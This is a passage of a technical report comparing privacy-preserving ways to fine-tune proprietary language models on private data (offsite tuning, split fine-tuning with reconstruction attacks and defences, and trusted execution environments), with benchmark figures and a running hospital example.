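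### The conflict between fidelity and secrecy

Since the user keeps the emulator, the provider wants one that is good enough to train with and too poor to use.

On OPT-1.3B, the plug-in model beats the tuned emulator by only 2.4 to 4.8 points, and all five tuned emulators score higher than the untuned full model. The distilled emulator, at 46.6%, gives the user 55% of the gain from full fine-tuning before the user returns anything to the provider. Returning the adapter raises this to 88%. A hospital that isn't allowed to send out letters might reasonably give up the extra 2.4 points and keep the emulator.

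Distillation narrows the gap between the plug-in model and the emulator, because it adds 2.5 points to the plug-in model and 3.4 points to the emulator. On individual tests, such as WebQuestions with plain layer-drop, the gap can disappear.

The provider can widen the gap between the plug-in model and the emulator by compressing the emulator more heavily, but the plug-in model then loses some quality. The ablations in *GradOT* show this on OpenBookQA, where full fine-tuning of OPT-1.3B scores 31.4%. When Yao and colleagues only removed channels from the feed-forward blocks, the emulator kept 80% of the weights and the plug-in model scored 34.0%, 2.0 points above the emulator. When they also reduced the rank of the attention matrices, the emulator shrank to 60% of the weights and the plug-in model scored 30.8%, 3.8 points above the emulator.

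ScaleOT's rank compression also reduces quality, by an amount that depends on the model. On OPT-1.3B, it lowers the plug-in model's score by 0.4 points and widens the gap from 3.0 to 3.7 points. On LLaMA-7B, it lowers the score by 3.0 points. So the version that ScaleOT recommends for secrecy is not the one that best preserves quality.

The conflict may ease as models grow. GradOT's lead over its own emulator rises from 4.8 points on OPT-1.3B to 6.1 on LLaMA-7B and about 9 on LLaMA-13B, although the last figure covers only four tests. On LLaMA-13B, the tuned emulator scored lower than the untuned full model on both ARC tests. Larger models may simply have more ability to lose when they are compressed.

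Even an emulator that performs a task very badly can evidently provide useful gradients for tuning the full model. In the *EMLoC* experiments, an emulator about half the size of InternVL2.5-8B scored only 42.1% on WebSRC after training. After the same LoRA matrices were corrected and moved into the full model, it scored 85.2%, close to the 87.4% from tuning it directly. With a smaller emulator that scored only 4.0%, the full model still reached 79.6%. But this method relies on an emulator fitted to the user's data, and it still loses some quality on at least one task. On WorldCuisines, a test of multicultural knowledge, the full model scored 48.8% with the larger emulator, against 53.4% with direct tuning.

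### Arithmetic and code

Multiple-choice tests are an easy case because the model only has to rank the answers it is given. Offsite tuning does badly on arithmetic word problems, which require a chain of correct steps. In *FedBiOT*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The untuned model, with a few worked examples in its prompt, solved 13.4% of the test problems. After offsite tuning it did worse, solving 9.9% when the emulator left out a fifth of the middle layers and 7.6% when it left out half.

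FedBiOT, the paper's own method, repeatedly retrains the emulator while users train the adapter and discourages large changes to the adapter in each round. Both measures address the problem in the previous section's two-number example, where the emulator's gradients are right at first and wrong later. FedBiOT reached 15.2% with a fifth of the layers missing and 14.0% with half missing. It therefore avoids the damage but adds less than two points to the untuned score.

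Wu and colleagues don't report a score for direct fine-tuning on this task. The small Llama 2 model that Liu and colleagues tuned on arithmetic for proxy tuning is the same size, and it solved 40.6% of the problems. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models differently, but it suggests that FedBiOT kept about 7% of the available gain and ordinary offsite tuning kept none.

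For code, Wu and colleagues trained on examples in nine programming languages and tested on four of them. With a fifth of the layers missing, the offsite-tuned model solved 13.2% of the Python problems on the first attempt and the FedBiOT model solved 14.9%. With half missing, they solved 8.8% and 13.3%. Wu and colleagues give no untuned scores for code, so it's unclear whether either method helped. The emulators with half their layers could hardly produce meaningful code.

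*FederatedScope-LLM* (2023) reports a similar decline on the original LLaMA 7B. When the researchers dropped 50% of the layers instead of 20%, the model lost much of what it had learned in pre-training, nearly lost its ability to reason step by step or write code, and learned hardly anything new. Yet CRaSh and ScaleOT improve question answering with emulators that leave out or replace a substantial part of the model. Errors probably accumulate when a model writes many words in a row, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks highest.

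### Larger and newer models

Users can also fine-tune a smaller open model themselves, which can be a harder baseline for offsite tuning to match. *EMLoC* compared offsite tuning of InternVL2.5-8B without distillation to direct LoRA tuning of the same model and of the 4-billion-weight version.

| Test | 8B, tuned directly | 8B, offsite tuning | 4B, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 84.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
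| Medical images (PMC-VQA) | 52.9% | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Web pages (WebSRC) | 87.4% | 76.1% | 84.8% |
| Multicultural knowledge (WorldCuisines) | 53.4% | 45.9% | 48.6% |

On the last two tests, a user would have been better off with the small model, which needs no provider. On charts, offsite tuning nearly matched direct tuning, but the researchers do not report how well the 8B model did before training, so it may have had little left to learn.

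They also applied their method to versions with 26 and 38 billion weights, using an emulator with about 5 billion. Scores rose on all three tests they tried, but they compared these scores only with those of the untuned models. The 38B model rose from 52.5% to 57.0% on medical images, better than the directly tuned 8B model. On web pages it rose from 79.0% to 82.1%, still below the directly tuned 4B model.

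In *Train Small, Infer Large*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion weights. Their method, LoRAM, trains LoRA matrices on a pruned copy of a model and then adds them to the original. Like EMLoC, it saves memory for people who already have the full weights. However, the model's publisher prepares the pruned copy in advance, much as a provider would prepare an emulator, so the training part of the experiment is relevant to offsite tuning.

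Training with a copy of Llama 2 70B that had almost 13 times fewer weights raised accuracy on GSM8K from 52.0% to about 57%, a better arithmetic result than any of the 7B experiments produced. Other abilities barely changed. Common-sense reasoning rose from 68.7% to 69.1% at best, and the share of programming problems solved within ten attempts stayed between 57% and 59%. Zhang and colleagues trained on general instructions rather than examples for each test, so large gains were unlikely, and the results are little evidence of how well the method would work for one specialised task.

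The LoRAM experiments with Llama 3.1 70B do include direct LoRA training of the full model. The LoRAM version's perplexity fell between those of the directly trained 70B model and a directly trained 8B model. It did better than the directly trained 70B model on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, and on one measure of programming.

These experiments used smaller and older models than the ones providers now want to protect. The tests that include both a proper baseline and a hidden-weights setting used models from 2019 and 2022 with fewer than 2 billion weights, and most of the answers were a few words long. Yao and colleagues say they lacked the resources to try a 70B model, and even the FedProxy experiments from 2026 used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. I expect the good results to carry over best to tasks where the model already has the ability and only needs to learn a format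 or style. Writing a hospital's discharge summaries is partly such a task, but the summaries are long, and a wrong dose or date matters more than the style. The hospital would have to test the plug-in model on its own summaries and compare it with a small open model that it had fine-tuned itself.

None of these papers appears to test a mixture-of-experts model, a common current design in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They also don't appear to adapt a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. The second gap may be harder to close. The tuned emulators in the *FedBiOT* experiments solved between 2% and 4% of the GSM8K problems, so reinforcement learning would have few correct answers to reward.

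## How does split fine-tuning work, and what does each side see?

Split fine-tuning avoids the main cause of quality loss in offsite tuning because it uses the provider's real layers instead of an emulator. But the provider receives numbers computed from the user's text at every training step, and without further protection it can reconstruct nearly all of the text from them.

### One training step

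In the two-part split, the user runs the first few layers and the provider runs the rest. The hospital feeds a discharge letter into its layers and sends the provider the resulting activations, along with the labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. The provider finishes the calculation, compares the model's predictions with the labels and works backwards through its own layers. It then returns the gradient for the activations it received, which the hospital uses to update its own layers.

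In the three-part split, the user also runs the last few layers and keeps the labels. If A stands for the user's first layers, B for the provider's middle layers and C for the user's last layers, one step goes like this:

1. The hospital runs the letter x through A and sends the provider the activations s_A = A(x).
2. The provider runs them through B and sends back s_B = B(s_A).
3. The hospital runs s_B through C, compares the predictions with its labels and updates C. It sends the provider the gradient for s_B.
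4. The provider passes this gradient backwards through B and returns the gradient for s_A.
5. The hospital updates A.

The extra round trip roughly doubles the network traffic, according to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. The provider can also update B, but B stays frozen in most of the experiments below. Fine-tuning then changes only A and C, and the user can keep both.

### Why the labels give away the text

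An image classifier's label might be a single word such as "cat", which reveals little about the picture. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so its labels are the training text shifted by one position. If the text is "Patient discharged with antibiotics", the input is "Patient discharged with" and the labels are "discharged with antibiotics". A provider that receives the labels has everything except the first word, so the two-part split gives almost no privacy for this kind of training, even if the activations reveal nothing.

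The hospital could count errors only on the doctor's summary, not on the letter. The labels would then contain only the summary, but the summary is also a medical record.

Keeping the labels from the provider gives limited protection, because the provider made the model and has its own copy of C, which turns activations like s_B into words. Withholding the fine-tuned version of C makes little difference, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights so slightly that the original copy still predicts the labels well.

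### Why quality need not fall

In step 4, the provider calculates

gradient for s_A = J_Bᵀ × gradient for s_B

where J_B is a table of how strongly each output of B responds to each of its inputs. This is the ordinary chain rule, the same calculation that one computer would do if it held the whole model. The provider uses the real B, so the gradient is exact up to rounding.

In the earlier two-number example, the output was a × e, the correct output was 1, and the provider kept e = 1. With a = 0.5, the user would send 0.5 and get back 0.5. The gradient of the squared error for that output is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1. The user sends −1, the provider multiplies it by e and returns −1, which is the full model's gradient. Training therefore continues to a = 1 and removes the error, while training on the emulator went on to a = 1.25. (In this tiny model the user could also work out e from the exchange.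 Whether that is possible with real layers is a separate question.)

Recent measurements mostly agree with this. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion weights. In two of its tests, Banking77 and CLINC150, the model sorts customer requests into 77 or 150 categories. With the two Llama models, a three-part split without any privacy defence scored within 0.2 percentage points of full fine-tuning on both tests. With the two Ministral models, it scored up to 2.8 points lower. The split versions trained only A and C, whereas full fine-tuning changed every layer, so the frozen middle probably explains most of that gap. Chance may explain some of it, because the scores appear to come from 1,024 test questions, which would make the standard error between 1 and 1.5 points.

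Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) compared split fine-tuning and offsite tuning directly in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*. The table gives average accuracy on four of the question-answering tests from the previous section (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, PIQA and WebQuestions). It also shows how well the provider could reconstruct the user's text, measured by ROUGE-L, which compares the word sequences of the reconstruction and the original. A score of 100 means the provider has the exact text.

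| Design | Accuracy, OPT-1.3B | Accuracy, OPT-6.7B | Text recovered during training | Text recovered during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 39.1% | 44.6% | – | – |
| Split, no defence | 49.8% | 53.8% | 85–94 | 83–93 |
| Split, with defences | 49.3% | 52.8% | 28–47 | 21–42 |
| Split, only the last layers trained | 46.5% | 51.5% | 24–44 | 22–43 |
| Offsite tuning | 47.6% | 52.4% | none | 100 |
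| Offsite training, split use | 47.2% | 51.9% | none | 20–38 |

The OPT-6.7B column is more informative. In it, split fine-tuning and offsite tuning trained the same number of layers, three at each end, and differed only in whether the user had access to the real 26 middle layers or an emulator with 14 of them. Using the emulator lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, and offsite tuning kept 84% of split fine-tuning's gain. For OPT-1.3B, the accuracy of the undefended split matches Xiao and colleagues' full fine-tuning scores to the decimal on all four tests. Shi and colleagues probably reused those scores on the assumption that the two methods are equivalent, so this column can't confirm that they are.

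If the user trains only the last layers, no gradients need to cross the network, which removes one source of leakage. But training fewer layers lowers quality. This version averaged 2.8 points lower than the defended split on OPT-1.3B and 1.3 points lower on OPT-6.7B. In most cases, the provider could still reconstruct nearly as much text from the activations.

### How much text the provider can recover

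Without a defence, the provider can recover nearly all the words in the training text. In the PrivPair experiments, which come from the same 2026 paper as the Llama and Ministral results, an attack called BiSR that combines activations and gradients scored between 95 and 100 on every model and dataset using ROUGE-1, which counts matching words and ignores their order. One of the three datasets, MentalChat16K, contains conversations about mental health and is probably the closest to hospital records.

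On these longer texts, the provider needs only its existing copy of the model to recover text, not a sophisticated attack. Its recovery score rose during fine-tuning and reached 65 to 71 by the end, because training the model to predict the user's text also makes the provider's copy more effective for recovering it.

This is also why adding random noise to the activations works poorly. The noise has to stop one copy of the last layers from predicting the text while still letting another copy learn to predict it. Noise was more useful in earlier work on images, where the user's labels revealed little and the provider needed a separate decoder to reconstruct a picture.

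The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how badly this compromise can turn out:

| Method | Accuracy, Banking77 | Accuracy, CLINC150 | Text recovered, Banking77 | Text recovered, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 54.3% | 61.2% | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.1% | 83.4% | – | – |
| Split, no defence | 70.9% | 83.6% | 97 | 98 |
| Noise on the word embeddings | 62.4% | 63.4% | 96 | 97 |
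| Noise on the activations | 52.5% | 60.2% | 97 | 98 |
| NoPeek | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97 | 79 |
| PrivPair | 66.4% | 79.1% | 8 | 4 |

(Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for tokens before the first layer. The recovery scores are for BiSR.)

Noise on the activations left the model slightly worse than it was before training and didn't protect the text. The researchers tuned the noise level, so a poor setting probably doesn't fully explain these results. Noise harmed some of the other models less, but BiSR still scored at least 95 against noise on the activations and at least 81 against noise on the embeddings.

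### Defences that change the activations

NoPeek adds a penalty to the training error for activations that remain statistically related to the input. Shi and colleagues' defended split uses a variant that measures this relation differently. It also compresses most of the transmitted numbers to 8 bits, because the penalty has little effect early in training. Together, the penalty and compression lowered reconstruction from about 90 to between 28 and 47, while average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on OPT-1.3B and about 1 point on OPT-6.7B. The published results don't separate their effects.

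This is hard to reconcile with the PrivPair experiments, where NoPeek often protected little and sometimes ruined the model. The models, tasks and attackers differ. In the PrivPair experiments, the provider knows the user's layers after every training step. Shi and colleagues appear to have trained their attack on the layers the provider originally handed out, and an attacker with newer information might do better against their defence. A hospital should probably not rely on the lower figures until someone has tested the same defence against both attackers.

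PrivPair takes a different approach. The user adds two small networks on its own side, one before the activations leave and one after they return:

- The obfuscation network W₁ changes s_A to s_A′ = W₁(s_A), and the user sends s_A′. The provider returns s_B′ = B(s_A′), which its copy of C can no longer turn into the right words.
- The recovery network W₂ takes s_B′ and the change that W₁ made, s_A′ − s_A. From these it estimates what s_B would have been without the obfuscation, and C continues from this estimate.

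Before fine-tuning starts, the user trains W₁ and W₂ together on public text that need not resemble its own data. W₁ learns to make the predictions from s_B′ as different as possible from the correct ones, with a penalty when W₂ can't undo the change. W₂ learns to restore both s_B and the final predictions. The user periodically retrains the two networks for a short time because A and C keep changing.

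With ordinary noise, protecting the text more strongly also gives C worse inputs to learn from. W₂ weakens this tradeoff by using information the provider lacks to recover better inputs for C, though the remaining error reduces accuracy. B also has to stay frozen, because if it trained on obfuscated activations, it would adapt to them and work poorly once the user removed W₁ and W₂.

On Llama-3.1-8B, PrivPair scored 4.5 points lower than the undefended split on both classification tests, the largest drop among the four models. On the other three, it scored between 1.6 and 3.0 points lower, except for one result that was slightly higher. Measured as in the previous section, PrivPair kept between 73% and all of the undefended split's gain. When the models wrote counselling replies, the scores with and without PrivPair differed by less than half a point. That is encouraging for a task like discharge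 summaries, although the scores measure word overlap, which wouldn't reveal a wrong dose.

BiSR's scores against PrivPair ranged from 0 to 27 and were highest for the mental health conversations. Some of that overlap may be common words that the provider would guess anyway. But it is hard to tell from these averages, or from the scores of 28 to 47 in Shi and colleagues' experiments, whether the recovered words include a patient's name.

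The PrivPair results also depend on an attacker that has not adapted to the defence. The researchers trained BiSR on ordinary activations and did not retrain it on obfuscated ones, because W₁ never leaves the user. They gave the provider every other advantage, including the user's current weights. PrivPair still needs testing against an attack designed for it.

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* lists other defences, most of which trade accuracy or speed for privacy. DualGuard first trains the user's layers away from their original weights, so the provider's copies are less useful for reading the activations. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, could hide the activations completely, but according to the survey, it is too slow and data-heavy for split fine-tuning of language models.

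All of these experiments assume that the provider follows the procedure and only looks at what it receives. The survey also describes attacks in which a dishonest provider returns false gradients that make the user's layers leak more information. Users can check gradients for signs of this, but researchers have shown that a provider can evade at least one such check. Most of this work used models much smaller than today's language models, so it's unclear how well the attacks or the checks would work when fine-tuning today's models.

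### Using the finished model

Fine-tuning lasts hours or days, while the hospital may use the finished model for years. With offsite tuning, the provider sees every new letter in full, which is why the first table lists 100. After split fine-tuning, the user can keep running A and C itself and send only activations. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a proprietary model in which the user holds only the first few layers. The provider then observes the user's input only through the activations, but as in training, it can learn a lot from them unless the user changes them first.

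Shi and colleagues combine the two designs. The user trains A and C with an emulator, so the training data never leaves the user in any form, then keeps the trained layers instead of returning them. To use the model, the user sends activations to the provider's real middle layers. With the penalty on revealing activations, reconstruction scored between 20 and 38, and average accuracy was about half a point below that of ordinary offsite tuning. This would suit the hospital better than either method alone, but it still has the emulator's weakness on harder tasks, and the user also keeps the emulator.

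PrivPair gives up this advantage. It was designed for groups of users who improve one shared model, so they upload their versions of A and C. The provider then has a complete model that works without W₁ and W₂. A single user could presumably keep A, C and both networks, and send obfuscated activations in normal use too, but the experiments didn't cover that.

### Fine-tuning over an interface, with the adapter at home

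A user could also keep the LoRA matrices and ask the provider only for calculations. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface with two operations. In the forward call, the user sends an input and the current LoRA weights, and the provider returns activations. A small output layer on the user's machine turns these into a prediction, and the user computes the error. In the backward call, the user sends the gradient for the activations, gets back the gradient for the LoRA weights, and uses it to update those weights locally.

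The provider doesn't have to store the adapter, but it sees the adapter and the inputs in every call. Only the labels stay with the user, and even they leak through the gradients and activations. When Zmushko and colleagues trained a model to classify sentences as positive or negative, the gradients formed two clearly separate groups, one for each label. The activations didn't separate by label at first, but they did as training continued.

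Their defence for the gradients does not reduce accuracy, because the backward calculation is linear. If the user multiplies the gradient it sends by 10, the result is 10 times as large. Suppose the true gradient is −1. The user can write it as 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10), send 10 and −10 in separate calls, and combine the two results using the weights 0.2 and 0.3, which it keeps secret. This gives exactly what sending −1 would have produced. Real gradients are long lists of numbers, and the user can split them into several random-looking lists in the same way, though this requires more backward passes.

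However, a provider that sees two successive versions of the adapter may be able to work out the gradient from the difference. One remedy is to alternate between independent servers, but this isn't possible if only one company offers the model. The method also suits classification better than generating text. Zmushko and colleagues consider cases where the inputs are already public, such as social media pages, and the labels are confidential. But the hospital needs to keep its inputs secret, and during training they include the summary the model is learning to write.

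*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) comes closer to giving only the user the adapter. The server multiplies encrypted activations by the base model's weights, and the user performs the remaining operations and holds the only copy of the LoRA matrices. This works with a public base model. If the model were proprietary, the user would see the inputs and outputs of individual weight matrices and could probably reconstruct them easily.

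*VeilTune* (2026) reverses the roles. A data owner helps train a model owner's secret adapter for an open-weight model without seeing the adapter. Neither arrangement, as it stands, suits a hospital that wants exclusive control of an adapter for a closed model.

### Low-level training services

Companies already sell a related arrangement that gives the user control over training without hiding the data. According to the documentation for Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the user writes the training loop in a short program that can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. The service supplies the heavy computation through a few main functions:

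- forward_backward takes the user's examples and error function, runs the model in both directions and computes gradients.
- optim_step uses those gradients to update the model.
- sample generates text from the current version of the model.
- save_state stores the state of the training run.

The user controls each training step, including which examples to use and how to measure the error. This makes reinforcement learning practical, because the user can sample answers from the real model, score them and train on the scores. Tinker trains only LoRA matrices, although Thinking Machines Lab believes these match full fine-tuning for many purposes.

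With Tinker, the model runs entirely on the provider's side, unlike in split fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the data as staying under the user's control, but the user still sends the examples to the service in the calls. The company promises never to train on them. The hospital would have to trust Tinker as it would any other hosted service.

Tinker mostly serves open-weight models, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion weights as of October 2026, and lets users download the weights they have trained. A user can therefore run the LoRA weights elsewhere with a public copy of the base model. Baseten sells a service with very similar functions, and its users can also download checkpoints (saved versions of the trained weights).

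These functions do not require an open base model, and Thinking Machines Lab has used them with a closed one. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage before a public release. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company offered that model for fine-tuning on November 5, 2026, while the weights were still closed, and planned to release them the following week after external safety tests. Until the release, users could train and query their own versions but could not download the checkpoints.

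## How does fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment work?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) holds the provider's full weights and the user's readable training data together on one machine and shields them even from the machine's operator. The software can then do ordinary fine-tuning, so the adapted model should be as good as it would be without any protection. But both sides have to trust the chips and the software.

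### How the protection works

Data encrypted on disks and networks normally has to be decrypted before a processor can compute with it, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy it from memory. A TEE's processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware also detects attempts to alter that memory or replace it with an old copy.

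Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program in this way. The newer TDX from Intel and SEV-SNP from AMD protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A virtual machine protected like this is called a confidential VM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX because standard AI software runs in it as usual. But the parties have to trust a full operating system rather than a small library.

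Language models are mostly trained on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host computer from accessing its memory, turns off tools that could reveal what it is computing, and encrypts the data it exchanges with the confidential VM. The newer B200 GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested also encrypt the links between GPUs.

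Attestation lets the user tell a real TEE from an ordinary machine whose operator claims it is one. When the confidential VM starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the loaded software that changes if the software does. The processor signs the measurement with a key that others can trace back to the chip maker. The GPU signs a separate report, which *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes in detail. Whoever checks the report sends the GPU a random number to include in it, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's list of correct values.

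Attestation protects the weights only if the decryption key depends on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a design for this:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key in a key service, a separate system that hands out keys under fixed rules.
2. The software in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
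3. The TEE sends the key service its attestation report, which includes the public key.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the TEE's public key and sends it back.

An attacker who forwards a genuine report from someone else's TEE therefore gets a reply that only that TEE can read. The design covers using a finished model, not fine-tuning it, but the keys for a fine-tuning job could be released in the same way.

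### One job from start to finish

Suppose the hospital and the provider use a server that belongs to a cloud company. A complete job could go like this:

1. The two parties agree on a training program, a base model, the settings and what may leave the TEE at the end. If the provider wants to screen for harmful jobs, that check has to be part of the program, because the provider won't see the letters.
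2. Both parties review the program's source code and build it themselves. With a reproducible build, they get identical files, so neither can slip in a hidden function.
3. The provider uploads the encrypted weights and the hospital uploads the encrypted letters and summaries. Each keeps its own decryption key.
4. The cloud company starts the confidential VM and its GPUs. The provider's key service and the hospital's key service check the attestation reports independently, and each releases its key.
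5. The program decrypts the weights and the letters inside the TEE and trains the model.
6. The program encrypts the results for the agreed recipients, and the cloud company shuts down the VM.

The review in step 2 is essential because attestation proves only which program is running. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of an approved program that has an export function and can still export the weights after passing every check.

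This is harder to rule out in fine-tuning than in ordinary use, because a training program has to write out a fairly large file. Limiting the file's size would help. In the GPT-3 example from the first section, the LoRA file was a ten-thousandth the size of the model, so a faulty program that could release only one such file would leak at most that share of the weights per job. The training logs need limits too, because they could contain pieces of letters.

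The review also restricts the user. Tinker can let customers write their own training loops because these never access the base model's weights. In a TEE, the user's code would run next to the readable weights, so the provider would have to inspect every change to that code or offer only a fixed set of training methods.

The way a cloud company manages its machines can expose even a good program. Many cloud companies use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across large groups of computers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM and read sensitive data. Their system, EnclaveX, measures the AI program separately from the VM, releases keys only to that program, and turns off functions for copying its memory. They designed it for training and fine-tuning as well as ordinary use, but benchmarked only ordinary use.

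### Who holds the adapter at the end

Full fine-tuning produces a complete set of weights, so the provider will want to keep the result inside a TEE or return it to its own servers. LoRA gives the parties more choice because the adapter is a separate file.

If the provider receives the adapter, the result is much like hosted fine-tuning, except that the provider has never seen the letters. The adapter may still reveal something about them. The hospital could instead ask to receive the adapter. It could then delete the adapter or decide who may use it, but couldn't run it without the base model.

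Third, each party could encrypt its own part, so that the adapted model runs only in a TEE to which both have released their keys. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system of this kind with a public base model. The adapter's owner keeps the decryption key, a TEE runs the adapter on a cloud company's machine, and a client sends text and gets back an answer. With a closed base model, the provider would also have to release a key. The hospital would have sole control of its adapter, but the provider could stop releasing its own key at any time.

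Running the finished model in a TEE also keeps new letters hidden from the provider, which offsite tuning does not do. Companies already sell this service. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the AI developer Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud company can see what customers send to its models, and it plans to publish the software so that auditors can check.

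### Why quality should not fall

Inside the TEE, the program computes with the real weights and letters. Encryption protects them in memory and on the links between chips, but the arithmetic uses the decrypted values. Training is therefore not affected by emulator mismatch or added noise.

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks one method of sending data to several GPUs at once, so some operations fall back on another. If that changes the order in which the GPUs add numbers, rounding may change the last digits of the sums, but there is no reason for the model to get worse.

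Few studies have measured accuracy directly. Asad and Grunseid trained two models with about 41 and 43 billion weights on eight GPUs in confidential mode, but compared only speed, which fell by 10 to 13%. The larger model was a mixture-of-experts model, a type that the offsite tuning experiments did not include. Reinforcement learning should also work, because the program in the TEE can generate answers with the full model and score them.

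*Trusting What You Cannot See* calls fine-tuning entirely inside a TEE impractical for large models, mainly because they need too much memory. This seems too strong for current hardware. The eight GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's server together have almost 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, while full fine-tuning of GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes and LoRA took much less. But the largest current models may need several servers, and Asad and Grunseid tested only one.

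*Trusting What You Cannot See* presents an alternative called AFTune, the after-the-fact check from the first section. Training runs on ordinary GPUs, and AFTune divides it into blocks of a few layers and a few steps. The provider sends the user fingerprints of the numbers at the edges of each block, so it can't change those numbers later without detection. The user then picks at random which blocks the TEE recomputes. If the provider had cheated in 5% of the blocks, checking 60 randomly chosen blocks would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. But the provider still receives the training data, so AFTune would not keep the hospital's letters private.

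### Keeping only part of the model inside

Some designs run only a small part of the computation in the TEE and send the rest, disguised, to ordinary GPUs. *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) presents one such design for fine-tuning a provider's secret model on a user's secret data in a third party's cloud.

The disguise relies on a simple cancellation. Suppose a layer has to multiply an activation of 3 by a weight of 2. The TEE picks a secret number, 5, and sends out 3 × 5 = 15 and 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The ordinary GPU multiplies these and gets 6, the correct product, without seeing either original. With real layers, the secret is a random matrix R. For activations X and weights W, the GPU computes

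(XᵀR)(R⁻¹W) = XᵀW

The TEE holds the layers that this trick doesn't work for, along with the layers that turn text into activations and back. Together, these layers contain about 5% of the weights in GPT-2 XL. Activations move in and out of the TEE at every transformer layer.

Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 with LoRA on four question-answering tests. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, the largest:

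| Method | WebQuestions | OpenBookQA | PIQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no protection | 32.4% | 34.2% | 74.1% | 93.5% |
| ObfuscaTune | 32.6% | 33.2% | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| ObfuscaTune with unsuitable random matrices | 0.0% | 14.8% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Offsite tuning | 19.9% | 28.2% | 73.6% | 93.2% |

Across all 16 combinations of model and test, models fine-tuned with ObfuscaTune scored on average 0.1 points lower than those trained without protection. The largest loss was 2.8 points, on OpenBookQA with the second-largest model.

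About half of ObfuscaTune's 12.7-point lead over offsite tuning on WebQuestions probably comes from a better training setup. The offsite tuning score is from Xiao and colleagues, whose full fine-tuning reached only 26.4%, compared with 32.4% for unprotected training in the ObfuscaTune experiments.

The third row shows that a hybrid can ruin a model's accuracy even though its equations are exact. Computers round numbers, and a matrix that stretches some directions far more than others magnifies the rounding errors. The condition number measures this imbalance and is never below 1. The smallest GPT-2's accuracy on WebQuestions was 16.8% at a condition number of 1, 14.7% at 128 and 0.3% at 160. ObfuscaTune therefore uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect without stretching, so their condition number is always 1.

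But orthogonal matrices also preserve lengths and angles, so the cloud company can work out how similar any two disguised activations are, even though it can't read them directly. Frikha and colleagues argue that the company has too few equations to recover the weights or the data, and they replace the secret matrices regularly, for example every hour. They didn't test any attacks, and they used a second ordinary GPU in place of a TEE.

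Other hybrids hide the weights by shuffling, rescaling or masking them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists about ten such designs and cites an attack on those that shuffle and rescale. The attack matches the disguised weights with those of a public model. If GPUs with a confidential mode are available, keeping the whole model inside the trusted execution environment is safer.

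### The user's data in the cloud

The TEE can be in the provider's or a cloud company's data centre, and the hospital sends its encrypted letters there. Several companies sell fine-tuning on this kind of hardware. Google Cloud offers confidential VMs with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs for fine-tuning and ordinary use. *Duality & Google Cloud launch confidential AI with GPU power* (Knowles, 2025) reports that Duality Technologies supports training language models in confidential VMs with H100 GPUs.

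Phala's *Private Training* is closer to the job described above. Each data owner encrypts its own dataset, several parties must approve the program, and the service trains a LoRA adapter in a TEE. The service then produces a signed record of the code, datasets and model, which a customer can show to a regulator.

These services mainly protect the data, and customers will usually have to supply a base model whose weights they can obtain. NVIDIA describes a use case in which the base model is also secret. A developer on Super Protocol, a marketplace for AI services, could lease a proprietary model and fine-tune a new layer on customers' private data inside TEEs. That is almost exactly what the hospital needs, but none of the leading providers of closed models appears to offer fine-tuning in this form yet.

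### The provider's weights on the user's premises

The provider can instead send encrypted weights to a server at the hospital, so the letters never leave the building. The best-documented example is Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which Shirodkar (2025) announced for organisations' own sites. The version with a network connection to Google requires a particular Dell server with eight H200 GPUs. The customer buys the server, and a Google technician comes to install the software.

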